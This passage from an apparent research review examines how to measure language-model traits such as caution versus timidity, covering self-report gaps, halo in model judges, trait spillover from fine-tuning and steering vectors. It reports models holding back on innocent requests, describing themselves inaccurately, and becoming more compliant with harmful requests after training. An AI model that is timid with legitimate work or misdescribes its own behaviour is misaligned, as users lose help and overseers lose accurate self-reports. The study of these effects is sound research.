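| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-descriptions barely correlated with people's ratings of their behaviour (mean correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain this, since people and judges agreed fairly well with each other. When Contreras corrected for unreliability, the correlations for four of the factors were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

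Verbosity was the partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, about 71% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings. But models' self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

Models' self-reports also vary with the type of item. Contreras ranked the models once by their answers to the statements and once by their answers to the scenarios, and the two rankings were unrelated, even for items about the same dimension. A comparison of behaviour with self-report therefore depends on which type of item was used.

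The result for Guardedness is the most relevant to measuring caution. People and model judges agreed about it more than about any other factor, so models evidently differ in how much they hold back, but the models' self-ratings did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself just below average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above.

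Contreras suggests that post-training attaches more value to caution than to elaboration, so models rate themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This could explain uniformly high scores, but the Guardedness scores ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale.

The wording of the ratings may also explain part of the gap. The questionnaire includes favourable descriptions of caution, whereas the raters' statement, "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked", is a criticism. A model that is cautious without being timid could accurately score high on the questionnaire and low with the raters. The gap would then partly reflect the difference between caution and timidity rather than a mismatch between self-report and behaviour.

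### A standard that judges and models may share

On Responsiveness, self-descriptions tracked the model judges' ratings much better than people's ratings (0.53 against 0.18). The judges and the models they rated were all trained to be good assistants, so they may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant sounds like. If so, a model that claims those qualities would also tend to write replies that a judge rates highly, while people who don't fully share that standard would rate them less highly.

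Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings. When Contreras statistically removed the effects of these features, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The judges did rely heavily on length when they rated Verbosity. Their Verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

One way to test for a shared component is to ask whether a single trait could account for all three correlations. Suppose self-report, judges and people each reflect the trait with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, none of them negative or above 1:

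1. Self-report and people correlate at *a* × *c*.
2. Self-report and judges correlate at *a* × *b*, and judges and people at *b* × *c*.
3. Multiplying the two correlations in step 2 gives *a* × *b*² × *c*, which can't exceed *a* × *c*.

For Responsiveness, that product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, so a single trait would require self-reports and people's ratings to correlate at 0.31 or more. They correlated at only 0.18. With 25 models, however, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a single trait. The 95% interval for the shortfall runs from no shortfall to 0.36.

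In a direct comparison, the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but this was one of five such tests and would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Noise can also affect this result, because each model's human score was based on about 37 ratings and noisy scores correlate less with everything. The product test avoids this problem because noise in the human ratings lowers both sides in the same proportion, but its result was inconclusive.

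Even a real difference would not show that the shared component is approval, because judges might notice some aspect of tailoring a reply that people miss, and the models might describe it accurately. The other factors also give little sign of a shared favourable standard. Judges' ratings on the unflattering Guardedness statement correlated only −0.11 with self-reported Guardedness. Having both people and models rate the desirability of the replies would test more directly whether the shared component is approval.

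### How to measure halo

A rater who gives the same reply high marks for several qualities may be showing a halo effect, or the reply may be good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in essay marking. Twelve model judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on the five competencies of a Brazilian school examination. Each competency is scored from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40.

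Sunkavalli first fitted a model of the scores in which the odds of reaching each step on the scale depend on the following:

log(odds of the higher step) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − replication effect − step difficulty

The replication effect allows for differences between the three rounds of marking. The equation gives an expected score for every essay, judge and competency. Subtracting it from the actual score leaves a *residual*, the part that overall quality and the judge's usual strictness don't explain. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between the residuals on different competencies.

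In this invented example, two judges score four essays on grammar and argument, and the expected score is the same for both competencies:

| Essay | Expected | Judge 1: grammar | Judge 1: argument | Judge 2: grammar | Judge 2: argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 40 |

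Judge 1's grammar and argument scores correlate at 0.5 only because essays 1 and 2 are better than essays 3 and 4. Once we subtract the expected scores, the correlation is zero. Judge 2's scores correlate perfectly after the same subtraction, because that judge marks both competencies up or down together. Only Judge 2 shows halo, though both judges' raw scores would suggest it.

The 12 real judges had a mean residual halo of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Raw correlations between the competency scores they gave were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, so most of the raw correlation came from real differences in essay quality.

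The size of residual halo depends on which other raters are in the analysis. In Sunkavalli's first comparison, the model judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the people had marked different essays, in English, on different qualities. When the judges marked the same English essays on the same qualities, they showed less halo than the people. On one set of essays, the median judge had a residual halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

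The same human ratings had given values between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the model judges. The halo of 0.264 is therefore not a fixed property of model judges that can be compared with a figure from another study. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or people show more halo.

Asking about each competency in a separate call lowered the median residual halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16 on 125 of the essays, and five of the six improved. This may be partly because a judge that produces all its scores in one reply has the earlier scores in its context when it generates the later ones.

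### From essays to character

The method should apply to ratings of character more readily than the numbers do. Researchers can have several judges rate the same replies on several traits, subtract the scores predicted from each judge's strictness and each reply's overall level, and check whether the residuals still correlate across traits. They can also ask about one trait per call.

Model judges may also differ in strictness when they rate behaviour, as they do when they grade essays. The judges' average marks for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although every judge's scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Excluding each judge from rating its own developer's models, as Contreras did, guards against self-preference, but it means that models from different developers are rated by different panels. A strict judge then lowers the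 scores of every developer's models except those of its own developer, which can create a false difference between model families.

An examiner has good reason to expect a better writer to do well on both grammar and argument. The overall level of trait ratings is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the rater's approval, a real tendency for good traits to occur together, or both. Subtracting it removes any real tendency along with the halo effect. McCrae and Costa raised the same objection about questionnaires.

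All five essay competencies also run from bad to good, so halo pushes them in the same direction. In a balanced set, halo that affected all four words equally would change only the evaluative contrast. Ratings of all four words could therefore show whether one model takes more risks than another, even if the rater had strong halo.

### Raising one trait and measuring 23 others

Ratings across existing models show which traits occur together, but not how changing one trait affects the others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one of 24 traits at a time and then measured the other 23. They did this in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

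They used four methods, though not every method on every model. Two changed only the prompt, one by describing the trait and the other by showing eight examples of it. The third, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model on 50 example answers. The fourth, reinforcement learning, rewarded the model for answers that scored high on the trait. One model judge, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100, using a separate rubric for each trait.

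Hunter and colleagues call the effect on an untargeted trait *spillover*. For a raised trait A and a measured trait B, it is:

S(A → B) = (score on B after raising A) − (score on B before)

The scores are averages over at least 100 test questions. Before averaging, the researchers stretched the ends of the 0–100 scale so that changes near 0 or 100 still registered. They also divided the scores by their standard deviation across answers, so a spillover of +1 is a rise of one standard deviation. The typical spillover was about a quarter as large as the effect on the targeted trait.

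Next came a factor analysis of 19 of the traits, which treated every altered version of a model as a separate respondent. It produced three factors, and they were very similar across the three models:

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
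| 3 | honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Risk affinity is in the same factor as narcissism and power-seeking. One would expect this if the judge treated boldness as rashness. A rubric that gave its highest scores for ignoring obvious dangers would build bad character into the measure of risk-taking. Fine-tuning for risk affinity also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, which fits recklessness better than well-judged boldness.

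Risk-taking and narcissism also go together to some extent in people, and models trained on human writing may have learned the association. Or the traits in the first factor may share a writing style rather than a moral quality. Sycophancy is not especially rash, and neither is claiming to be sentient, which loaded 0.54 on the same factor, but a grand, emphatic style could raise the scores for all these traits. Hunter and colleagues removed test questions whose example answers differed on several unintended traits, but they acknowledge that natural answers never show only one trait.

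The paper describes the general form of the rubrics, but the wording for each trait is in the evaluation files. The wording for risk affinity would help to decide between these readings, because it would show whether the rubric rewards taking a good gamble or taking any gamble. The battery also tests whether a model weighs the probability and size of each outcome instead of fixing on the worst one, which allows another check. This kind of reasoning should weaken if training makes the model rash, but not if it makes the model bold.

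### When a good trait makes others worse

If desirability were the only thing connecting traits, raising a good trait should raise other good traits and lower bad ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation did close to the opposite. Averaged over the three models, it had these effects:

| Measured trait | Spillover from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Punitiveness | +0.62 |
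| Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Caring about the user | −0.52 |

Some of this might have happened whatever the training was for. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on neutral answers that targeted no trait, and separately averaged the spillover from all the targeted traits, which they call *drift*. In Qwen3.5-9B, average drift raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. Neutral training moved both traits in the same directions, but by only 0.15 and 0.34.

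The drift was towards the base model, so further training seems to have undone part of what post-training had added. The cooperation figures average three models and the drift figures come from one, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of cooperation. Drift could still account for much of the harmful compliance and perhaps all of the loss of care.

Cooperation may also have spread through its descriptive content. Someone who complies with a harmful request is cooperating with the person who made it. A model could learn to go along with requests in general, so that a desirable trait led to undesirable behaviour without any change in how favourably the model presented itself. This would explain the harmful compliance but not the drop in agreeableness.

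Other results make a single good-to-bad dimension less plausible. Training for narcissism left spitefulness almost unchanged (−0.05), although both traits are plainly bad, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. The three factors are weaker evidence against a single dimension than these spillovers, which do not depend on rotation. Rotation can spread general approval across several factors, as it does with the Big Five.

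Each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run, so any single figure could partly reflect chance. The researchers rescored 1,200 answers with a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. Random judging errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but both judges could be applying the same standard of good behaviour, and people made only spot checks. The experiment is good evidence that traits don't all move together from good to bad, but weaker evidence about which descriptive traits do move together.

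### Scoring caution and timidity separately

Model judges can answer narrow questions without just repeating their overall verdict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. They asked about each attribute separately, with the replies in both orders, and left two judges that strongly favoured one position out of the main analysis.

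Two judges agreed about which reply had more of an attribute 91.9% of the time when they preferred the same reply overall, and 85.9% of the time when they preferred different ones. If each judge had rated its preferred reply higher on every attribute, judges with different preferences would have disagreed about nearly all of them.

The average somewhat overstates agreement because it includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Judges with different favourites agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness but 64.2% on factual accuracy. They may find it even harder to agree on whether behaviour is cautious or timid, because that depends on whether the danger is real.

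The Guardedness prompts in Contreras's study illustrate the difficulty. They were requests for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence, an argument for banning guns, an explanation of magic mushrooms and their risks, and a list of manipulation tactics to look out for in a friend's relationship. All four have an innocent purpose, so a model that held back on them would look timid, and a model that was careful only about serious dangers would have had little chance to show that care.

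A rater therefore needs to see the same model in situations where holding back is sensible and in others where it is needless. To tell them apart, the rater needs information such as what could go wrong, how likely that is and what the user loses if the model declines. A researcher can then assess separately how readily the model holds back and how well it distinguishes real dangers from imagined ones.

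The questions should be as specific as the situations. "Did the reply take a precaution that the danger justified?" measures caution, and "Did the reply withhold help although the danger was slight?" measures timidity. A model can score high on both, because a rater can answer yes to the first question for one reply and yes to the second for another. Matching questions about justified and unjustified risks would cover boldness and rashness. If each question goes in a separate call, and the same people and model judges rate every model, differences in the scores are less likely to come from halo effects or an unusually strict panel.

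## Contrastive prompts and trait directions inside models

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can look for traits in these activations without asking the model to describe itself or a rater to judge its replies. But they first need prompts that bring out the trait, and the wording of those prompts conveys approval and disapproval, as the wording of a questionnaire does.

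### How to make a trait vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to make vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. For a trait such as caution, it works like this:

1. A strong language model receives a description of the trait and writes five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair elicits caution and the other suppresses it. The same model writes 40 questions that give caution a chance to show, and a rubric for scoring the answers.
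2. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The other 20 are for checking the finished vector.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit the instruction. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, for example, kept only answers that scored above 70 or below 30.
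4. The researchers average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers on each side.
5. They subtract the average for the suppressing side from the average for the eliciting side. The result is the trait vector.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions. Everything that differs between them stays in the vector, whether or not the researchers intended it. The filter in step 3 can add unintended differences, because a judge with a halo effect would keep the worst-looking rash answers and the best-looking cautious ones. When people checked a sample of answers for Geng and colleagues, they saw the intended trait in 79% of those the filter had kept, found 15% ambiguous, and saw the opposite trait in 6%.

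To measure a trait with a finished vector, researchers calculate how far the activations for a new text point in the vector's direction. To *steer* a model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a vector for carelessness, the model's carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100.

The usual way to compare two vectors is by their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

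### Combining two confounded pairs

Suppose a researcher makes prompts for all four words of a balanced set. Let **d** be the shift in a model's average activations that comes from describing someone who takes few risks, and **e** the shift that comes from approval. Both are lists of numbers, not single numbers. If the two shifts simply add up, the four prompts move the activations by these amounts:

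- cautious: **d** + **e**
- timid: **d** − **e**
- bold: −**d** + **e**
- rash: −**d** − **e**

A vector for cautious minus rash is therefore 2**d** + 2**e**, which weights description and approval equally. A vector for timid minus bold is 2**d** − 2**e**. The average of the two vectors is 2**d**, because the approval terms cancel. This average is the descriptive contrast, D, computed from activations instead of ratings.

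In the invented example below, activations consist of only three numbers, which stand for taking few risks, approval and kindness:

| Vector | Few risks | Approval | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious − rash | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Timid − bold | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind − cruel | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The vector for cautious minus rash has a cosine of 0.45 with the direction for taking few risks and 0.89 with the direction for approval, so it mostly represents approval. It also has a cosine of 0.8 with kind minus cruel, although caution and kindness share no descriptive content here. The average of the two pairs has a cosine of 0 with kind minus cruel.

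The approval cancels only if it adds a shift of the same size and direction in both pairs. If the shift is **e₁** between cautious and rash but **e₂** between bold and timid, the average is 2**d** + **e₁** − **e₂**, and **e₁** − **e₂** is left over.

Their sizes could easily differ, because post-trained models don't fully follow some disapproving prompts. With prompts that named only the trait, Geng and colleagues got enough usable answers for 255 of 402 trait scales. For 18 of the 54 scales with one morally harmful end, the model gave too few answers that expressed that end. Suppose a model's rash answers go only halfway, both in risk and in how bad they look, while the other three prompts work fully. The average of the two pairs is then 1.75**d** − 0.25**e**. It includes some disapproval on the low-risk side, because the rash answers no longer look bad enough to offset the timid ones.

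Geng and colleagues solved the problem by naming a fictional character along with the trait, which produced enough answers at the harmful end of all 54 scales. Characters also have other qualities, so the researchers used five for each end of a scale. Vectors from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.60 for the same trait and about 0 for different traits. Most of what the prompts added was therefore specific to the trait, but a villain who is both rash and cruel could still mix cruelty into a vector for rashness.

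### A trait against its absence

Many trait vectors don't compare two opposite traits at all. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, define theirs as the average for answers that express a trait minus the average for answers that do not. This leaves open what the other answers are like. A model that is not being cautious might be bold, rash or just neutral:

| Answers on the other side | Vector for caution |
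|---|---|
| Bold | 2**d** |
| Rash | 2**d** + 2**e** |
| Neutral | **d** + **e** |

In all three cases the researcher has asked for an absence of caution, and the amount of approval in the vector depends on how the prompt writer and the model interpreted that request. Sometimes the two sides are nearly balanced in desirability. For the trait "consistent", Feng and colleagues pair an instruction to prefer traditional and established methods with one to prefer innovative and unconventional methods. A sensible adviser might do either. But the procedure does not require this balance, and nobody rated how desirable the two sides were.

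The model's default behaviour adds to the problem. Zeng and colleagues measured 17 traits that a clinician might show, such as empathy and premature reassurance, in two open models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the traits as desirable. Without steering, both models strongly showed the same six traits, all of them among those seven. If an instruction to suppress a trait mostly returns a model to its default behaviour, a vector for a bad trait will point from good behaviour to bad, while a vector for a good trait will capture little difference at all.

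Contrasting a trait with its opposite specifies what the far end of the vector represents, but it does not separate the trait from approval or disapproval of it. Fitz and colleagues' prompt for low agreeableness describes the model as extremely immoral, extremely dishonest, unkind, stingy and selfish. Their prompt for high agreeableness describes it as moral, honest, kind, generous and unselfish. Neither prompt includes a favourable description of low agreeableness, such as frankness, or an unfavourable description of high agreeableness, such as gullibility.

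Their questionnaire results for GPT-4.1 show how far such prompts reach beyond their trait. These are its scores from 1 to 5, calculated from the published effect sizes:

| Trait measured | No prompt | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Neither high nor low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.13 | 4.92 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.05 | 4.57 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| Openness | 3.95 | 4.62 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
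| Extraversion | 3.45 | 3.73 | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| Neuroticism | 2.47 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 3.00 |

The low-agreeableness prompt reduced conscientiousness by 1.37 points, but most of this drop could come from the model no longer giving its flattering default answers rather than from an evaluative effect. The prompt in the last column, which asked for medium agreeableness, reduced conscientiousness by 1.05 points, because the model then scored about 3 on everything.

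A trait vector would instead compare the high prompt with the low one, without the default. The gap is 1.89 points for conscientiousness and 2.09 for openness, and all five traits differ in the approved direction. Part of this may be real overlap, since an immoral person probably does break more rules. But artistic interests, which count towards openness, have little to do with being kind or honest. A vector built from these two prompts would probably contain a lot of general goodness and badness along with agreeableness.

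### The main axes among hundreds of traits

If many trait vectors share a component of approval, that component should appear as a main axis when researchers analyse the vectors together. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) for 240 traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The main axis had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

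This looks much like the general evaluative factor in questionnaires, but Lu and colleagues interpret it as similarity to the Assistant, the helpful character that post-training teaches a model to play. They had already analysed vectors for several hundred roles and found that the main axis ran from roles like evaluator and consultant to roles like ghost and bard. The model's default activations were close to the evaluator end. The same axis appeared in the base version of Gemma, so models probably learn it from ordinary text before post-training moves them along it.

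Approval and similarity to the Assistant are hard to tell apart, because developers train the Assistant to have traits people approve of. The exceptions are useful here. These are some of the traits whose vectors were nearest to and farthest from each model's default activations:

| Model | Nearest to the default | Farthest from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist | petty, poetic, romantic |
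| Qwen 3 32B | meticulous, earnest, generous | impulsive, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | patient, diplomatic, supportive | petty, sarcastic, edgy |

Few people would call being poetic or romantic a fault, or being structuralist a virtue. These traits fit better with a difference between sober and playful manners, which resembles the tight–loose dimension in Peabody and Goldberg's ratings of people. The axis probably combines approval with this descriptive difference. That is a problem for studying caution, because a cautious character is likely to be both more sober and more admirable than a rash one. A cautious-minus-rash vector could therefore make a model behave more like the Assistant in general, not just more cautiously.

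Geng and colleagues found two large axes instead of one. They took their trait scales from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people had rated fictional characters between opposites such as cowardly and brave. They built a vector for each of 385 scales in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting one end from the other. Two axes accounted for most of the variation:

| Axis | Share of variation | Typical scales |
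|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | 37% | knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, precise–vague |
| Warmth | 22% | warm–cold, kind–cruel, forgiving–vengeful |

No other axis accounted for as much as 10%. The pattern closely matched the one in people's ratings. Geng and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of scales was related in the ratings and in the model's vectors, and the two measures correlated at 0.77 across 73,920 pairs.

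The two axes suggest that evaluation has at least two dimensions in Qwen, and they resemble those Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 when they analysed people's judgements of how similar trait words were. One of the 1968 axes ran from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad.

Evaluation dominates even though Geng and colleagues tried to keep it out of the situations they gave the model. Their instructions for writing scenarios forbade any in which one response was more ethical or implied greater competence. Neutral scenarios evidently weren't enough to remove evaluation when the model was still playing someone kind or cruel.

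The axes also contain descriptive content. The intellectual axis includes vocabulary size, and a vector that averages activations over whole answers will pick up how the answers are written. Geng and colleagues found signs of this when they used their vectors to measure the personalities of 256 characters from quoted dialogue. The results agreed with human ratings for most characters, with a median correlation of 0.33 over all 385 scales. But Little John, whom people rate as a warm companion, scored as cold because his lines are blunt. Similarly, a vector for caution might respond to hedged sentences from a model that goes on to take large risks.

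### One desirability score may not be enough

The two axes matter for balanced sets because a single desirability rating combines both kinds of goodness, so items matched on that rating can still differ on each axis. In the studies of people, the worry was that a respondent might prefer "bold" to "cautious" just to seem effective. Similarly, a vector computed from a balanced set can still partly reflect approval.

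Suppose that cautious answers seem more competent than rash ones by 4 points but equally warm, and that bold answers seem warmer than timid ones by 4 points but equally competent. The total difference in approval is 4 in both pairs, so a researcher with one desirability score would consider them matched. These are the evaluative parts of the vectors:

| Vector | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
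| Cautious − rash | 4 | 0 |
| Timid − bold | 0 | −4 |
| Average of the two | 2 | −2 |

The average should be a vector only for taking few risks, but steering with it would also make the model seem more competent and colder. A judge that called the steered model more careful could be responding to its apparent competence. Matching the words on warmth and competence separately would prevent this, if these are the only two kinds of approval that matter. Geng and colleagues studied only one small model, so it is uncertain whether larger models have the same two axes.

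### Testing approval with the angles between vectors

Published cosines provide a rough test of whether approval is all that trait vectors have in common. If it is, the vectors for two approving traits should point in similar directions, and an approving and a disapproving trait should point in opposite ones. Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning that the cosines are close to 0, but several are a long way from it:

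| Pair | Cosine | Sign that shared approval predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 | positive |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | negative |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 | positive |
| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 | negative |

Three of the pairs fit the idea that the model links traits people disapprove of. The link between nervous and careless is the most informative, because the two traits involve nearly opposite attitudes to danger. Feng and colleagues used definitions that describe a nervous person as watchful for threats and a careless one as comfortable with minimal planning. They suggest that the model learned the link from texts in which anxious people are also inattentive, but people's disapproval of both traits would explain it too.

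Approval does not explain why the outgoing and careless vectors have a positive cosine, since being outgoing is desirable and being careless usually is not. The study's definition of "careless" also mentions being spontaneous and flexible, so the word may not be a criticism here. But if the careless vector carried approval, its cosine with calm should be positive, and it is strongly negative. Approval therefore cannot explain both pairs, however "careless" is read, and the vectors must also share some descriptive content. For example, outgoing and careless people may both seem impulsive, and calm people the opposite.

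This also makes the high cosine between calm and dependable harder to interpret. If the two vectors shared only approval, equally strong in each, approval would have to account for 75% of each vector's squared length. They could instead share descriptive content such as steadiness, which is how Feng and colleagues explain the high cosine.

The angle between two vectors also poorly predicts the effects of steering. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a cosine of 0.601, but adding the nervousness vector raised the model's carelessness score only from 2.8 to 10.5, while adding the carelessness vector at the same setting raised it to 83.8. The model may not respond in proportion to how far it is steered toward carelessness, so a vector's carelessness component can be substantial and still too small to change many answers.

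### Balancing the prompts or subtracting afterwards

Instead of balancing the prompts, a researcher can make vectors from ordinary prompts and then remove what they have in common. If **s** is the shared direction, scaled to a length of 1, the corrected version of a vector **v** is:

**v** − (**v** · **s**) **s**

The product **v** · **s** is the amount of the shared direction in the vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes this operation for several shared directions at once. A stronger version in the same paper removes the directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, so that the model can't reintroduce them as it processes the text.

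Subtraction needs no balanced sets, so it could work for traits like dishonesty that have no approving word. But vectors can share description as well as approval, and the formula removes both. In the invented example from earlier, the vector for cautious minus rash was (2, 4, 0) and the one for kind minus cruel was (0, 4, 2). Their main shared direction is the direction of their sum, (2, 8, 2). Removing it from cautious minus rash leaves (1, 0, −1), which has no approval, only half of the original caution, and a component pointing away from kindness.

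Using more traits reduces the damage if their descriptions are unrelated. With *n* vectors of this form, each keeps 1 − 1/*n* of its own description, or half with two traits and 95% with twenty. But more traits don't help if the admirable ones also resemble each other in description, as conscientious, methodical and calm do.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes a speech model with vectors for four emotions. The vectors for angry and happy had a cosine of +0.69, and most of each lay along a direction that three of the four emotions shared. After that direction was removed, the cosine was −0.56, and steering towards anger made the model sound angry less often than no steering did. The vector for sad had little of the shared direction and hardly changed, which suggests that steering towards anger failed because of what the researchers removed, not because they disturbed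 the vectors. Angry and happy speech are not equally pleasant, so the shared direction probably represented something descriptive, such as energy.

Personality vectors also overlap heavily, so subtracting what they share could remove much of each one. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) made one vector for each Big Five trait. In four models, a single axis accounted for 50 to 56% of the variation among the five vectors, and three axes accounted for 93 to 96%. They kept these shared axes and discarded the rest as probable noise, which is nearly the opposite of subtracting what the vectors share. When they steered Llama 3 8B up and down on each trait, a GPT-based judge's scores for its answers to everyday situations differed by an average of about 2.1 points on a five-point scale.

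This shows that vectors built from the shared axes can steer a model, but not what the axes represent. They may represent part of each trait's description or they may represent approval. If they represent approval, the judge may have scored answers higher on agreeableness or conscientiousness because they were more pleasant, so some of the steering may only look like a change in the trait.

Two other methods reduce overlap without subtracting anything from a finished vector. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, so that each adapts to the ones before it. This greatly reduced the overlap between traits such as extraversion and openness. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses regression to find the direction that best predicts each trait score, and these directions also overlapped little.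 When the paper instead used the direction of greatest variation for each trait, the directions tended to align.

Trait vectors can overlap little, however, and still each contain a lot of approval. If kindness is good in a warm way and diligence in an intellectual way, their vectors can be perpendicular while each still runs from good to bad. The 385 vectors of Geng and colleagues had an average cosine of 0.003 and nearly cancelled when added together, but this doesn't show that they had no approval in common, because the order of the two ends was arbitrary. The approving word came first on some scales and second on others, so approval would have cancelled even if every vector had contained a lot of it.

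Balancing has a clear advantage here, because the researcher decides what to cancel before looking at the activations. But it requires extra prompts and a search for suitable words, and a model may not act out the disapproving words.

The two methods can also be combined. In a balanced set, subtracting timid and rash from cautious and bold gives an evaluative vector alongside the descriptive one. Averaging this vector over several sets, such as ones on risk, spending and ambition, would give a direction for approval in which the descriptions largely cancel out. A researcher could then subtract that direction from the vector for a trait that has no balanced set. In the invented example, removing pure approval from cautious minus rash leaves (2, 0, 0), the same direction as balancing. This would work less well in a model whose directions for approval and caution are not perpendicular, since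 subtracting one would again remove part of the other.

### Steering results without matched prompts

No published steering experiment seems to have used a vector built from all four words of a balanced set, or from other prompts matched on approval. The closest evidence comes from a safety test by Feng and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of their ten vectors and counted how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts from AdvBench. Without steering, 25.3% of its answers were unsafe.

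Four of the ten traits happen to form something like a balanced set. Being consistent, which in this study means preferring proven methods, is a fairly favourable way to avoid risk, and being nervous is an unfavourable one. Being inventive is a favourable way to take risks, and being careless an unfavourable one. The unsafe answers came to:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes few risks** | consistent: 20.5% | nervous: 21.1% |
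| **Takes many risks** | inventive: 29.8% | careless: 29.1% |

Steering towards avoiding risk was clearly safer than steering towards taking it (a descriptive contrast of −8.65 percentage points), while steering towards an admirable trait was no safer than steering towards a bad one (an evaluative contrast of 0.05 points). The nervous and careless vectors had opposite effects on safety despite their cosine of 0.601, so whatever they share was not what changed the number of unsafe answers.

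Nobody designed these traits as a balanced set, and picking four out of ten after seeing the results can make a pattern look neater than it is. There are no desirability ratings for the prompts, and "consistent" may be closer to neutral than to a compliment. The vectors also differed in strength. At this setting, the carelessness vector raised its own trait by 81 points and the consistency vector by only 18. Still, the inventive vector made the model less safe and the nervous one made it safer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the vectors mainly added approval.

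## How a balanced test for language models would work

No published study appears to have given language models a full battery of balanced sets. The closest is the questionnaire from Okada and colleagues, which pairs equally desirable statements about different traits, but one end of each trait is still more desirable than the other. The best precedent is a study of people. *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1989) reports giving 20 German sets to 300 adults, each of whom brought three friends or relatives who rated that adult on the same words.

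### Choosing the words

Borkenau and Ostendorf kept a set only if all four words passed three tests:

1. On a scale from −3 to +3, judges rated the desirability of the approving words above +1 and of the disapproving words below −1.
2. Judges found each word closer in meaning to the one that shared its description than to the one that shared its approval. For example, *firm* had to be closer to *severe* than to *lenient*.
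3. When other judges learned that someone was firm, they thought the person more likely to be severe than lenient.

These sets would suit language models:

| Behaviour | One pole | Other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | cautious, timid | bold, rash |
| Spending | thrifty, stingy | generous, extravagant |
| Enforcing rules | firm, severe | lenient, lax |
| Speaking candidly | frank, tactless | diplomatic, dishonest |
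| Keeping to a course | consistent, rigid | flexible, indecisive |
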